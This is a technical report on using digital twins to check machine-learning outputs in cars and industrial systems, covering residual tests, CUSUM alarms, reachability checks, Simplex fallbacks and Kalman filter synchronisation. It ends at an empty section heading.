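# Digital twins as a check on machine-learning outputs in industrial and automotive systems

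## What a digital twin is and why a learned model needs an outside reference

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular machine, vehicle or plant that is repeatedly updated to match data from it. Aerospace engineers built many of the early twins to track wear in airframes and engines. A twin can also be used to check other software. It predicts what the machine should be doing, so an engineer can compare that prediction with the output of a learned model (a component, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data) before a controller acts on the output. The check matters most where no onboard instrument can confirm the output.

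Electronic stability control depends on a car's sideways speed, but the instruments that measure it directly cost too much for series production, so the car's software has to infer it from accelerations, steering angle, wheel speed and yaw rate (how fast the car turns about its vertical axis). In *Cross-Vehicle Transferability of Lateral Velocity Estimation on Production Vehicles*, Schäfke, Ehlers and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to do this with recordings from a compact car. They then ran it unchanged on data from an SUV and a van, both of which carried a reference instrument that measured the true sideways speed. In the compact car, the network's root-mean-square error was 0.022 m/s. When the van drove steady circles, its true sideways speed reached about 2 m/s, higher than any in the training data, and the network's output levelled off at about 1 m/s.

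A reading of 1 m/s is plausible because a vehicle in a tight turn can slip sideways at that speed. Without a reference instrument aboard, a production van's stability controller would have had no obvious basis for rejecting it.

Electric motors pose the same problem. Overheating damages the permanent magnets in the rotor, but methods of measuring its temperature directly have not reached series production, according to *Data-Driven Permanent Magnet Temperature Estimation in Synchronous Motors with Supervised Machine Learning* (2020). Software estimates the temperature instead. *Parallelizable Complex Neural Dynamics Models for PMSM Temperature Estimation with Hardware Acceleration* (2025) reports a neural estimator with an average error below 1 K in an experiment on a real motor, which is very good for the motor and conditions tested.

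### Why the network's own confidence does not settle it

Many networks attach a confidence score or an error band to each answer. The sideways-speed network has neither, but adding one would not have solved the problem by itself. A score is useful when it is calibrated. In an example from *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors, predictions with a calibrated score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Developers usually establish calibration on data like the training data, and the survey warns that it often breaks when conditions change. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) concludes that engineers cannot use raw scores to detect failures, since a network can be wrong with high confidence.

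Measurements mostly show that a model's own estimates of uncertainty become less reliable as data departs from what it was trained on. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compared methods that put an interval around each prediction, meant to contain the true value a stated share of the time. On familiar data, methods that set the interval's width from past errors achieved the stated rate on all seven datasets. Their coverage fell under mild changes in the data, and under severe changes no method that had to answer every time reached its stated rate. Discarding the least confident predictions may not help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) set aside the least confident 10% of predictions from models that interpret satellite images, and the benefit shrank to zero as the images departed further from the training data. For the most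 overconfident models, accuracy got worse. Object detectors for driving have a similar weakness. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that confidence scores became less trustworthy in low visibility, most of all for a transformer-based detector, while lightweight one-stage detectors held up better. Correcting the scores after training may not solve the problem either. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) notes that corrections fitted to familiar data fail on unfamiliar data, and proposes a method that accounts for how familiar each input is.

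Some confidence measures do fall when a model's inputs are noisy or its error is large. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) added heavy random noise to the inputs of six regression problems. Its new method's confidence fell clearly on all six, while that of two common methods barely changed. In *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Machine Learning in Virtual Sensors for Vehicle Sideslip Angle Estimation*, Kalyanasundaram, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues (2025) built a network that estimates the angle between where a car points and where it is going. The network's stated uncertainty was high at its worst error, which was a large 8.23 degrees.

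Confidence scores are useful, but a network computes its score from the same inputs as its answer, and largely with the same fitted weights, so whatever misleads one can mislead the other. Even a perfectly accurate score would only indicate that the 1 m/s output was unreliable, without giving the controller a better value.

A second estimate, made by a different method, can do that. Schäfke and colleagues also ran an extended Kalman filter, a conventional estimator that predicts the car's motion from equations containing its mass, dimensions and tyre stiffness, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. When the van drove in circles, the filter's error was 0.216 m/s and the network's was 0.572 m/s. The researchers did not use one estimator to check the other, but their error figures allow a rough guess at how such a check would have performed. In the compact car, the two estimates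 could hardly have differed by more than 0.23 m/s. At the peaks during the van's circles, they must have differed by about 0.4 m/s or more, so an alarm threshold between those values would have caught the network's error.

In the SUV, the same alarm would have wrongly rejected the network's value when the filter was least accurate. The filter's error reached 1.63 m/s at that moment, while the network's error was never more than about 0.86 m/s on the same set of manoeuvres.

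Part of the explanation may be that the filter was set up for the wrong vehicle. The researchers kept the compact car's parameters, including its mass of 1,720 kg, for an SUV of about 2,150 kg and a van of about 2,650 kg, so that both estimators would be at the same disadvantage. They could not separate this effect from the effect of the different manoeuvres. The filter was still an outside reference for the network, but it did not model the van or the SUV, whereas a digital twin is meant to model the specific vehicle it is used to check.

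### What counts as a digital twin

A digital twin of a particular van would store that van's mass and keep correcting the value as people loaded and unloaded the vehicle. An ordinary simulation represents any van of that design and keeps the parameters the engineer set.

The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), written by a US expert committee, says a digital twin is more than simulation and modelling. It defines a twin as a virtual representation that mimics a system's structure, context and behaviour, receives data from the system dynamically, can predict, and informs decisions. It also treats two-way interaction as central, with data flowing from the machine to the model and the model's results flowing back to change the machine or how people run it.

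A popular classification is based on which of those flows are automatic. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) illustrates it with a car. The design drawing is a digital model, since no data pass automatically between it and any car on the road. The mileage and speed on the dashboard form a digital shadow, which reflects the car's state but cannot affect it. A digital twin also requires data to flow back to the car automatically. The National Academies are less strict and allow a person to provide the return flow by reading the model's result and deciding what to do.

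In practice, people use the term more loosely than either rule allows. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) explains the distinction and acknowledges that its system is a shadow, which for security reasons will hardly ever control anything, but still calls it a twin. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026), about a nuclear reactor, describes one-way data flow as typical of nuclear facilities, which operators isolate against cyberattack. A set of NASA slides answers "What is a Digital Twin?" with Humpty Dumpty's remark that a word means just what he chooses it to mean. Several experts told the National Academies that the term has no agreed definition.

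People also disagree about how good the model has to be. In one well-known definition, Grieves and Vickers require the twin to describe a product fully, from the atomic level up. Glaessgen and Stargel require an "ultra-realistic" simulation that uses the best available models. In *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, Mertens and Denil (2025) find both demands excessive. They want models that suit the purpose and do not require the twin to mirror the machine in real time. They seem right about detail when the twin is used to check a learned model, since a few equations of motion may be enough to expose a wrong sideways speed. Timing is less flexible, because a check on a steering command is useless if it finishes after the wheels have turned.

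In this report, a digital twin is a model of one particular physical system, and the two continually exchange data. Measurements from the system repeatedly update the model, and the model's predictions influence what the system does, even if only through an alarm that an operator reads. For checking machine-learning outputs, the measurements matter more than the predictions' influence on the system, because they keep the twin consistent with the actual machine.

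### What a twin can check, and what passing the check means

Learned models in cars and plants produce three kinds of output that a twin might monitor. One kind is an estimate, such as the sideways speed or the magnet temperature. Software that calculates a quantity from other measurements is called a virtual sensor, and a twin can check its output directly by calculating the same quantity.

A perception result is harder to check. A driving detector outputs boxes with a class, position, size and orientation, which are used for object tracking and collision avoidance. A twin of the car models the car's own motion, so it can expose some errors, such as a parked lorry that appears to move five metres when the car has moved one. But it has no information about a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. Ferreira and colleagues point out that in open surroundings, only learned models can pick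 out pedestrians in camera images. A laser will detect that something is ahead, but a car that braked fully every time would be almost unusable. A twin can therefore test whether a detection is consistent with the car's motion and with earlier detections, but often it can't check more than that unless it also models the surroundings.

The remaining kind of output is a proposed action, such as a steering angle or a valve setting from a learned controller. An action has no true value to compare it with, but the twin can simulate its consequences to check whether they stay within limits. Ferreira and colleagues observe that traditional safety monitors work at this stage and often assume that the perception behind the decision is correct. A braking command that is sensible for the reported obstacle can be wrong if the detector has misplaced that obstacle.

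In all three cases the check tests whether an output is plausible, meaning compatible with what is known about the physical system. An output is correct if it matches the truth or, for an action, if its real consequences are acceptable. The van's 1 m/s would pass any test that only excludes impossible speeds. Comparison with a twin narrows the range of errors that can go undetected, but an estimate that passes can still be wrong by as much as the check's tolerance plus the twin's own error. If the tolerance is 0.3 m/s and the twin may be off by 0.2 m/s, an accepted value may be off by 0.5 m/s. A failed check doesn't prove that the output is wrong either, as the SUV shows.

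### Where the idea comes from

Engineers compared instruments with equations for decades before the term "digital twin" came into use. Engineers can catch a faulty sensor by installing three and comparing them, but this is expensive. Analytical redundancy, which control engineers developed from the 1970s on, replaces the extra sensors with a calculation. For example, a car's yaw rate at low speed is roughly *v* tan(*θ*)/*ℓ*, where *v* is the speed, *θ* the angle of the front wheels and *ℓ* the wheelbase. At 5 m/s, with the wheels turned by 10 degrees and a wheelbase of 2.6 m, the yaw rate should be about 19 degrees per second, so a sensor reading of 5 degrees per second would show that something is wrong.

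A disagreement between the yaw-rate sensor and the formula may mean that the sensor has failed, or that the car is sliding and the formula no longer applies. Kalyanasundaram and colleagues start from Isermann's work, which uses this comparison to diagnose sensor faults, but they focus on the second case. They trust the sensor and take the disagreement as a sign that the same simple model's sideslip estimate is unreliable too. The model's yaw-rate and sideslip errors did tend to grow together, with a correlation of 0.73. A twin that checks a neural network uses the same arithmetic, but the value in doubt is the network's output.

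NASA traces the idea of a digital twin to the 1960s and a "living model" of the Apollo mission, and recalls that engineers used several simulators to analyse the oxygen-tank explosion on Apollo 13. The National Academies instead say that Michael Grieves's 2005 work on managing products through their life cycle laid the groundwork, and that the term emerged around 2010, while NASA was drawing up technology roadmaps under the co-leadership of John Vickers. In *The Digital Twin Paradigm for Future NASA and U.S. Air Force Vehicles* (2012), Glaessgen and Stargel made the case for using digital twins for aircraft and spacecraft. They argued that certification and fleet management relied on statistics about materials and on an assumption that test conditions resembled real operation, and that this approach would probably be inadequate for lighter vehicles under heavier loads. They proposed a simulation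 that mirrors the life of its "flying twin".

A digital twin models a single machine and follows it through its loads, repairs and wear, whereas classical fault detection often used one set of equations for a whole type of machine. *The Digital Twin Concept* (Kobryn, 2020) describes simulating a specific product from current knowledge about it. The definition that the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics adopted in 2020, as quoted in slides from the National Academies, refers to an "individual/unique physical asset". The difference from earlier methods is partly one of degree, since control engineers had fitted model parameters to running equipment long before 2010, and the National Academies note that weather forecasters have long merged measurements with numerical models.

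### What different kinds of evidence can show

Evidence on whether such a check works in practice comes from both theory and test rigs. Theory can prove that a check will catch every error above a certain size if the twin stays within a stated accuracy, but it cannot show that a given twin does so. Test rigs come closer to answering that question because an experimenter can create a fault, measure the true value, and count the missed errors and false alarms. However, a rig tests the check only against faults that somebody thought of.

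Vehicle studies add real roads, tyres and sensors, or simulations of them. Their results depend heavily on which vehicles and manoeuvres the researchers chose, as the van and the SUV show, and recorded traffic does not change when a check overrules the car. Systems in service are exposed to wear and unusual conditions that experiments leave out, but the true value is usually unavailable, so an error that nobody noticed goes unrecorded. Such evidence may also be scarce. Mertens and Denil cite a literature survey by Dalibor and colleagues, which found very few publications that verify a twin against its machine while both are running. Rules and standards are a different kind of evidence. They set out what a manufacturer would have to demonstrate before relying on a check, but a system can comply with them without anyone having measured how often its check is wrong.

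## How the comparison works: predictions, residuals and alarms

Suppose a neural network estimates the gap to the car ahead from camera images. It outputs 40.0 m, then 37.0 m a tenth of a second later. Either figure is ordinary in traffic. The car also has a digital twin that tracks both vehicles with radar. The twin also estimated the first gap at 40.0 m, with the cars closing at 10 m/s, so it predicts a gap of 39.0 m a tenth of a second later. The residual, the difference between the network's output and the twin's prediction, is 2.0 m.

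Whether 2.0 m is a lot depends on how accurate the two estimates usually are. Say that the twin's prediction has a standard deviation of 0.3 m and the network's output has one of 0.4 m. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the combined standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 m. Dividing the residual by this gives the scaled residual:

*s* = (*y* − *ŷ*) / √(*σ*ₙ² + *σ*ₜ²) = (37.0 − 39.0) / 0.5 = −4

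Here *y* is the network's output, *ŷ* is the twin's prediction, and *σ*ₙ and *σ*ₜ are their standard deviations. The software compares the absolute value of *s* with a threshold. If the threshold is three, the check raises an alarm and the controller never acts on the 37.0 m. The cycle then repeats with the next output.

Without the radar in this example, the twin could miss a constant error in the network's readings. Suppose the twin started each prediction from the network's previous reading instead. If the network overestimated every gap by 2 m, it would report 42.0 m and then 41.0 m. The twin would also predict 41.0 m for the second reading, so the residual would be zero. Errors that the twin and the network share cancel out in the residual. A later section covers this problem.

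An engineer can measure *σ*ₙ on test data, or the network can supply a new value with each output. If the network supplies it, an imprecise output can pass the check. For example, a network that attached a standard deviation of 2.0 m to its 37.0 m output would pass easily, because the combined standard deviation would be about 2.02 m and *s* would be about −1. That output is consistent with the twin but too uncertain to use for braking, so the controller needs a separate limit on how uncertain an accepted output may be.

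### Checking several outputs together

A network usually reports several things about the car ahead, such as the gap and how fast it is changing. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, set out the standard test for this case. They check sensor readings against a Kalman filter, but the arithmetic is the same when the value in doubt comes from a network. The residuals go into a list, or vector, **r**, and the test combines them into one number:

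*z* = **r**ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ **r**

The matrix **Σ** holds the variance of each residual and the covariance of each pair. Murguia and Ruths calculate it as **CPC**ᵀ + **R**, where **P** describes the uncertainty of the filter's estimate of the system's state, **C** converts that state into predicted readings, and **R** describes the noise in the readings. When a twin checks a network, **R** describes the network's error instead. With only one output, *z* is *s*².

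If nothing is wrong and the errors are Gaussian, *z* follows a chi-squared distribution with mean *m*, the number of outputs. The engineer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and calculates the threshold from that distribution. For two outputs and a rate of 0.27% per test, the threshold is about 11.8.

The combined test can catch errors that separate tests miss. Suppose the residuals for the gap and its rate of change normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.6, and each is off by two standard deviations. If both are too high, *z* is 5 and the outputs pass. If one is too high and the other too low, *z* is 20, well over the threshold. Two separate tests with thresholds of three standard deviations would pass both cases.

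Engineers can use the same number, *z*, to check whether they have set the uncertainties correctly. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that calculating it requires only the readings and predictions, not the true state, which is rarely available outside a simulation. If *z* for two outputs averages 6 over weeks of normal running, the uncertainties are too low. The average won't show whether the error is in the twin's uncertainty or the network's.

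### Small errors that last

A knock to the camera might make every reported gap 0.5 m too long, which is one combined standard deviation. A test that checks each reading separately is slow to detect this error. With a threshold of three standard deviations, about one reading in 44 would raise an alarm, so at ten readings a second the first alarm would take 4.4 seconds on average. With a threshold of four, it would take over a minute.

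A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is quicker because it adds up the evidence from successive readings:

*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + *s*ₖ − *b*)

Suppose *b* is 0.5 and an alarm sounds whenever *S* exceeds 5. In normal running *s* averages zero, so each reading lowers the sum by 0.5 on average, and the maximum stops it from falling below zero. After the knock *s* averages one, so the sum climbs by about 0.5 per reading and passes 5 after roughly ten readings, or one second. A second sum with the sign of *s* reversed detects gaps that are too short. If errors are independent and Gaussian, the two sums together produce about 77 false alarms an hour, slightly fewer than the single-reading test with a threshold of three.

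Murguia and Ruths add up *z* instead of *s*, so their version handles several outputs and errors in either direction. They prove that setting *b* above *m* keeps the sum from growing without limit when nothing is wrong. A much larger *b* would hide small faults. Neither version can locate the fault, because a twin that predicted every gap 0.5 m too short would raise the sum in the same way.

### What a tight threshold costs

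The car runs ten tests a second, or 36,000 an hour, so false alarms from noise add up even if they are rare. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from a software vendor, gives an average of one false alarm per 370 readings at a threshold of three standard deviations, which would be one every 37 seconds in the car. The table shows how often false alarms occur at higher thresholds, again assuming independent Gaussian errors, and how likely a single test is to catch a network error of 2.0 m.

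| Threshold (standard deviations) | False alarms per hour | Chance of catching a 2.0 m error in one reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 97 | 84% |
| 4 | about 2 | 50% |
| 5 | about 0.02 (one in two days of driving) | 16% |

An error of 2.0 m equals the threshold of four combined standard deviations. Noise from the network and the twin moves the residual up or down, so it lands above the threshold only 50% of the time. To be caught almost every time at the first reading, an error must be about two standard deviations larger than the threshold, which is 3.0 m in this case.

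These rates are very sensitive to the assumed uncertainties. If rain doubles the network's standard deviation to 0.8 m but the check still assumes 0.4 m, the alarm limit stays at 1.5 m. The true combined standard deviation is then 0.85 m, and false alarms rise from 97 an hour to more than 2,800.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. If it makes the car brake, the driver behind may hit it. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) considers a car that wrongly brakes at 8 m/s² on a motorway while another car follows, both travelling at 130 km/h. It concludes that false detections matter less for safety than missed objects do in that kind of driving. False detections still slow the car unnecessarily, and *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect as the total speed a car loses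 to objects that aren't there.

The trade-off between detection and false alarms is harder in practice than the table suggests. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested monitors that predict when a learned driving planner is about to plan a collision. These monitors use an alarm threshold, as digital twins do, though they aren't twins themselves. At one false alarm every two minutes, one monitor detected between 34% and 54% of the collision episodes, depending on the planner. At one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. The researchers had only 50 minutes of driving data, so they could not measure performance at one false alarm per hour, which would be closer to what a carmaker needs.

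### When errors come in runs

The calculations above assume that the error in each reading is independent of the others. In practice, a low sun or a partly hidden bumper affects a camera's readings for many frames in a row, so if one reading is 1 m too long, the next probably will be too.

This changes how the readings that cross a fixed threshold are spread out, but not their share of the total, provided the standard deviation is right. If each excursion lasts about ten readings, the 97 false alarms come as roughly ten episodes of a second each. That may be easier to tolerate, but it undermines the common remedy of raising an alarm only after two bad readings in a row. That rule would cut false alarms to about one every four hours if errors were independent, but it would remove hardly any of the ten-reading episodes.

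When errors come in runs, an engineer can also underestimate the noise. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, neighbouring readings differ very little, and estimating the noise from those differences gives about a third of the true standard deviation. A limit set at three times that estimate would be less than one true standard deviation.

The cumulative sum is affected most, because it relies on random errors cancelling out. When the correlation between successive readings is 0.9, every 19 readings in a long average carry about as much information as one independent reading. *EWMA and CUSUM control charts in the presence of correlation*, a study from Virginia Tech, warns that dependence between readings can significantly change how such tests behave. The safest course is to run the check on long recordings of normal operation and count the separate alarms.

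The network's dangerous errors also come in runs, which is a reason not to judge a check by single readings. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found in driving simulations that a car following another avoided more collisions as its detection rate rose to about 75%, but further increases did not help. The longest stretch without a detection mattered much more. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a detector that misplaces an oncoming car in frame after frame, so the automated car misjudges the oncoming car's speed and turns left across its path.

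### Telling a real violation from a chance one

Formulas for the residual are hard to write when a controller steers the machine, because each sensor error changes the steering, which changes where the machine is at the next reading. Simulation can replace the formulas. Woodcock, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Runtime Monitoring Using Environment-Aware Digital Twins*, did this for an agricultural vehicle that follows a straight line at 1 m/s and should stray no more than 0.1 m to one side. All their data are simulated and a simple formula steers the vehicle, so the study shows how to set up a monitor but does not test one on a learned model.

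The position noise in their example has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the same as the limit, so a vehicle exactly on the line would produce a reading beyond the limit about 16% of the time. A single such reading is therefore weak evidence that the vehicle is off the line.

Woodcock and colleagues added noise to the twin by running 10,000 simulations, each with random errors in position, heading, speed and steering. They recorded how far and for how long the vehicle strayed over the limit. They kept only the largest and the longest excursion from each run, because excursions within a run affect one another, as the controller is already steering back after each one. The results show the violations that noise alone would cause.

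While the vehicle is operating, the monitor first measures the noise in each sensor and actuator signal by its moving standard deviation and compares it with the noise in the simulations. If the two differ too much, it alerts the user that the simulations used wrong assumptions and need repeating. The monitor also compares any violations it measures with the simulated ones and warns that the vehicle is unsafe if they don't match.

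Checking the noise is valuable because a twin can stop being a fair reference even when the vehicle and its controller are working properly. The same idea would suit a check on a neural network, whose normal errors might change in size when it rains. A violation that fits the expected noise can still be dangerous, for example if the limit marks the edge of a ditch, so engineers have to decide beforehand whether the expected violations are acceptable. The researchers' simulations help with that decision too. They showed that a better GPS receiver reduced violations more than a better steering motor did.

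The method needs measured noise levels and a lot of computation. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 runs would not be feasible for a sufficiently complex machine and suggest using faster approximate models.

### Simulating a command before carrying it out

When the monitored output is a steering or braking command, the twin simulates it before it reaches the actuators. The simulation starts from the machine's current state and predicts its path over the next few moments. If that path leaves a safe region, the check rejects the command.

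Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, built such a check for a one-tenth-scale racing car. They fitted a model to the car's motion and tried it with several controllers, including a learned one that imitated examples of driving. A single simulated path would not be enough, because nobody knows the car's exact position or friction. Their software calculates the reachable set instead, which contains every state that the car could reach within the chosen time given stated limits on those unknowns. In symbols, it accepts a command only if

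*R* ∩ *Λ* = ∅

where *R* is the reachable set and *Λ* contains the walls, the obstacles and the places that other cars could reach. The method never looks inside the controller, so it works equally well for a neural network and a textbook formula.

It is difficult to choose the horizon, which is how far ahead the twin simulates. A full-size car driving towards a wall at 20 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by 8 m/s², needs 25 m to stop. If the twin simulates "keep going" for one second, the path covers 20 m, so the check accepts the command until the wall is 20 m away. Even with full braking from there, the car hits the wall at about 32 km/h. A longer horizon fixes this, as does simulating the command for a single control period followed by full braking, and accepting it only if the car would stop short of the wall.

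Looking much further ahead also causes a problem, because small unknowns grow. If another driver may speed up or slow down by 3 m/s², that car's position is uncertain by 1.5 m either way after one second and by 37.5 m after five. A check that allowed for every possible position would reject almost every command in traffic. Musau and colleagues assume that other cars keep their speed and direction over the short prediction period, which keeps the set of possible positions small but does not protect against a car that swerves.

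Errors in the model of the car matter just as much. The reachable set contains the car's real path only if the car stays within the limits the engineer wrote down. If a wet road halves the available braking, the stopping distance in the example doubles to 50 m, and a check that still assumes dry tarmac will accept commands it should reject. A twin with an up-to-date friction estimate has an advantage over a fixed model here.

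Computing time is the remaining limit. The racing car's controller makes a new decision every 50 milliseconds, and a full-size car at 20 m/s covers a metre in that time. Musau and colleagues build the reachable set out of boxes that always contain the true set but are somewhat too large. They start with a coarse version and, if time remains, halve the time step, which doubles the number of boxes and roughly doubles the work. As long as the calculation finishes, a slow computer leads mostly to needless rejections, because the coarse boxes touch obstacles that the car would miss. But the researchers used ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee deadlines, and accepted that the software would occasionally miss one.

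Engineers can avoid much of this work by doing the math in advance. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) derives a formula from a proof about the car's motion, and software then only has to plug in the current numbers. In the paper's simplest example, the car's position *p* must stay above zero and the controller picks a new velocity *v*⁺ every *T* seconds. The formula is *p* + *T* *v*⁺ > 0, which takes almost no time to evaluate. The proof still depends on a model of the motion, and more realistic models lead to longer formulas.

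Slower processes leave time for a full simulation. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a procedure for automated laboratories in which AI software requests experiments and robots carry them out. Before the robots begin, the system reserves the equipment, records its state, simulates the request on a twin, and tests the result against temperature, pressure and other limits. Reserving the equipment matters because the simulation depends on the recorded state. If a reactor warms up between the check and the action, the result may no longer apply.

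### What happens after an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to reject the output and hold the last accepted value. In the car example, that value is 40.0 m, which is off by about 1 m after a tenth of a second and 10 m after a second, so holding works only for brief glitches. Using the twin's prediction is better because it accounts for the gap shrinking at 10 m/s. But the twin's prediction then replaces the output it was supposed to check, and is itself unchecked.

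In the example, the rejected 37.0 m is the more cautious figure. If the twin is wrong and the network is right, replacing 37.0 m with 39.0 m makes the car brake later than it should. A careful controller would therefore act on the shorter gap while the two disagree.

Another option is to alter an unsafe command just enough to make it safe. In *Safe-SDL*, a filter passes on safe commands from the AI software unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the closest permitted command. If the software requests 900 W of heating but the vessel stays within limits only up to 700 W, the filter passes on 700 W.

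If the disagreement lasts, the machine needs a fallback. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) lists several, including a return to the last valid state, a local controller, a more conservative policy, a human operator and a safe shutdown. It recommends that the fallback be simple, independent of the system that failed, and validated beforehand. A shutdown suits many industrial plants better than cars, because a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new hazard.

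The best-known way to organise this is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. Engineers have since applied it to aircraft and spacecraft. It combines a controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe with another that is simple enough to verify. A monitor switches control to the simpler one when the machine nears the edge of its safe region. Engineers first used the design to try out new controllers and update software on running systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A neural network fits the role of the unproven controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same arrangement for machines that use large language and vision models.

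The hard part is the switching rule, which engineers have to design afresh for each system. Musau and colleagues note that always choosing the safe controller would be perfectly safe, but the machine might get little done. Switching back to the original controller too soon is also risky, because control could bounce between the two. Their racing car switches back only after 30 control periods of acceptable commands, or 1.5 seconds. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) ended up with a waiting time of 12.45 seconds for a wheeled robot, which therefore spent long stretches under its safe controller. Sharp corners on one test track also led to situations that the reachability analysis had not covered, although the robot still met its safety requirement.

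The original Simplex, like other monitors of decisions, relies on perception being correct, so the fallback can still drive into an obstacle that the network has missed. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) is part of a line of work that extends the design to perception, so that a second method also checks what the car has detected.

### Errors that leave no residual

A residual can expose an error only if the error changes something that the twin predicts. Suppose a detector reports a road sign at the kerb 25 m ahead, with the correct position, height and speed, but the object is really a pedestrian standing still. As the car approaches, the distance and angle change just as the twin predicts, because a person and a post at the same spot follow the same geometry. The residual stays near zero, so a tighter threshold or a more accurate twin would not expose the error. A simple laser would not expose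 it either, because it shows only that something is there.

Both readings of the scene are equally consistent with physics until the "sign" moves. At a normal walking pace, the pedestrian covers half a metre in a little over a third of a second. A twin that treats signs as fixed would then show the error as a growing residual, but by that time the pedestrian may already be in the road.

Similarly, if a camera system in a factory misreads the label on a drum, and the liquid inside has the same density and viscosity as the expected one, every flow and level will match the predictions of a twin of the pumps and tanks until the liquid reacts differently.

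An overlooked object leaves no residual either, unless another sensor reports it. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) concludes the same about its monitor, which uses a redundant sensor source to check for missed and invented objects. The paper also says that a monitor simpler than the system it checks will catch only some of that system's errors, and it focuses on wrong positions and speeds, which plausibility checks can help detect.

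## Keeping the twin matched to the physical system

In the car example, the twin's predicted gap had a standard deviation of 0.3 m. That figure holds only while radar readings keep correcting the twin. Without those readings, the twin would go on predicting a shrinking gap after the car ahead had pulled away.

Synchronisation means updating a twin from sensor data so that it keeps matching the physical system. The software has to correct the state, which describes the system's current condition, such as the gap and the closing speed. It also has to correct the parameters, which describe how this machine behaves, such as the mass of a loaded van or the grip of its worn tyres. Engineers also have to decide when the sensors should send their data.

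How fast a twin must update depends on the physical system. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) defines "real-time" as the minimum computing speed that allows uninterrupted prediction and control of the system. A greenhouse twin that updates every minute can meet that definition, while a car twin that updates every second probably does not.

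### Correcting the state

*Semantic Communication for Rate-Limited Closed-Loop Distributed Communication-Sensing-Control Systems* (2025) describes two models that a twin needs to track a moving object. One predicts the object's next state from its current one, and the other relates the state to what the sensors should read. The paper notes that the prediction model may differ from the object's real motion, so the sensor readings have to keep correcting its predictions.

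A Kalman filter does this in a repeating cycle. In the earlier example of the gap to the car ahead, the cycle starts with an estimated gap of 40.0 m and a variance of 0.072 m², or a standard deviation of about 0.27 m. The closing speed of 10 m/s is treated as known to keep the arithmetic short.

The filter first predicts that the gap will be 39.0 m a tenth of a second later. Either driver may have braked or accelerated slightly in that time, so the filter adds 0.018 m² to the variance. This brings the variance to 0.09 m², or a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The check compares the neural network's output with this prediction.

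Then a radar reading of 38.5 m arrives. The radar is fairly coarse, with a standard deviation of 0.6 m and so a variance of 0.36 m². The filter calculates the gain, which is the share of the disagreement that goes into the correction:

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2

*P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* is the variance of the reading. The radar reading is 0.5 m below the prediction, so the filter lowers its estimate by a fifth of that difference, from 39.0 m to 38.9 m. The variance falls to (1 − 0.2) × 0.09 = 0.072 m², its value at the start of the cycle, and the cycle repeats.

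A more precise radar, with a standard deviation of 0.15 m, would raise the gain to 0.8 and move the estimate to 38.6 m. The higher the gain, the more the twin follows its sensor rather than its own equations. The next section covers how the gain affects fault detection.

In practice the closing speed is uncertain too, and one radar reading can correct both quantities. If the true gap is shorter than predicted, the cars were probably closing faster than the twin estimated. A filter can use this relationship between errors to estimate a quantity that no sensor measures. If the estimated speed has a standard deviation of 1 m/s and its error has a correlation of −0.6 with the error in the gap, the gain for the speed is −0.4 per second. The same disagreement of −0.5 m then raises the estimated closing speed from 10.0 to 10.2 m/s.

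The Kalman filter gives the most accurate estimate when the equations are linear and the errors are Gaussian. Most machines are not quite linear, so engineers often use the extended Kalman filter, which replaces each curved relationship with a straight line near the current estimate. This works if the curve is gentle and the estimate is close to the true state.

A single estimate works badly when the evidence supports two very different answers. If the car ahead is approaching a fork, it may go left or right, and an estimate halfway between would put it in the crash barrier. A particle filter instead tracks hundreds or thousands of guesses at once. It predicts where each guess leads, gives more weight to those that fit the new reading, and draws a new set in proportion to the weights. Some guesses can follow the left branch and others the right until the readings show which one the car took.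 This takes more computation because the model has to run once for every guess.

Moving-horizon estimation suits systems with hard limits. A tank cannot hold a negative volume and a valve cannot be more than fully open, but a standard Kalman filter can produce such estimates. A moving-horizon estimator uses all the readings from a recent window, perhaps the last two seconds, to search for the sequence of states that best fits them and the equations without breaking a limit. It has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which is easier in a chemical plant than in a car.

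### Correcting the parameters

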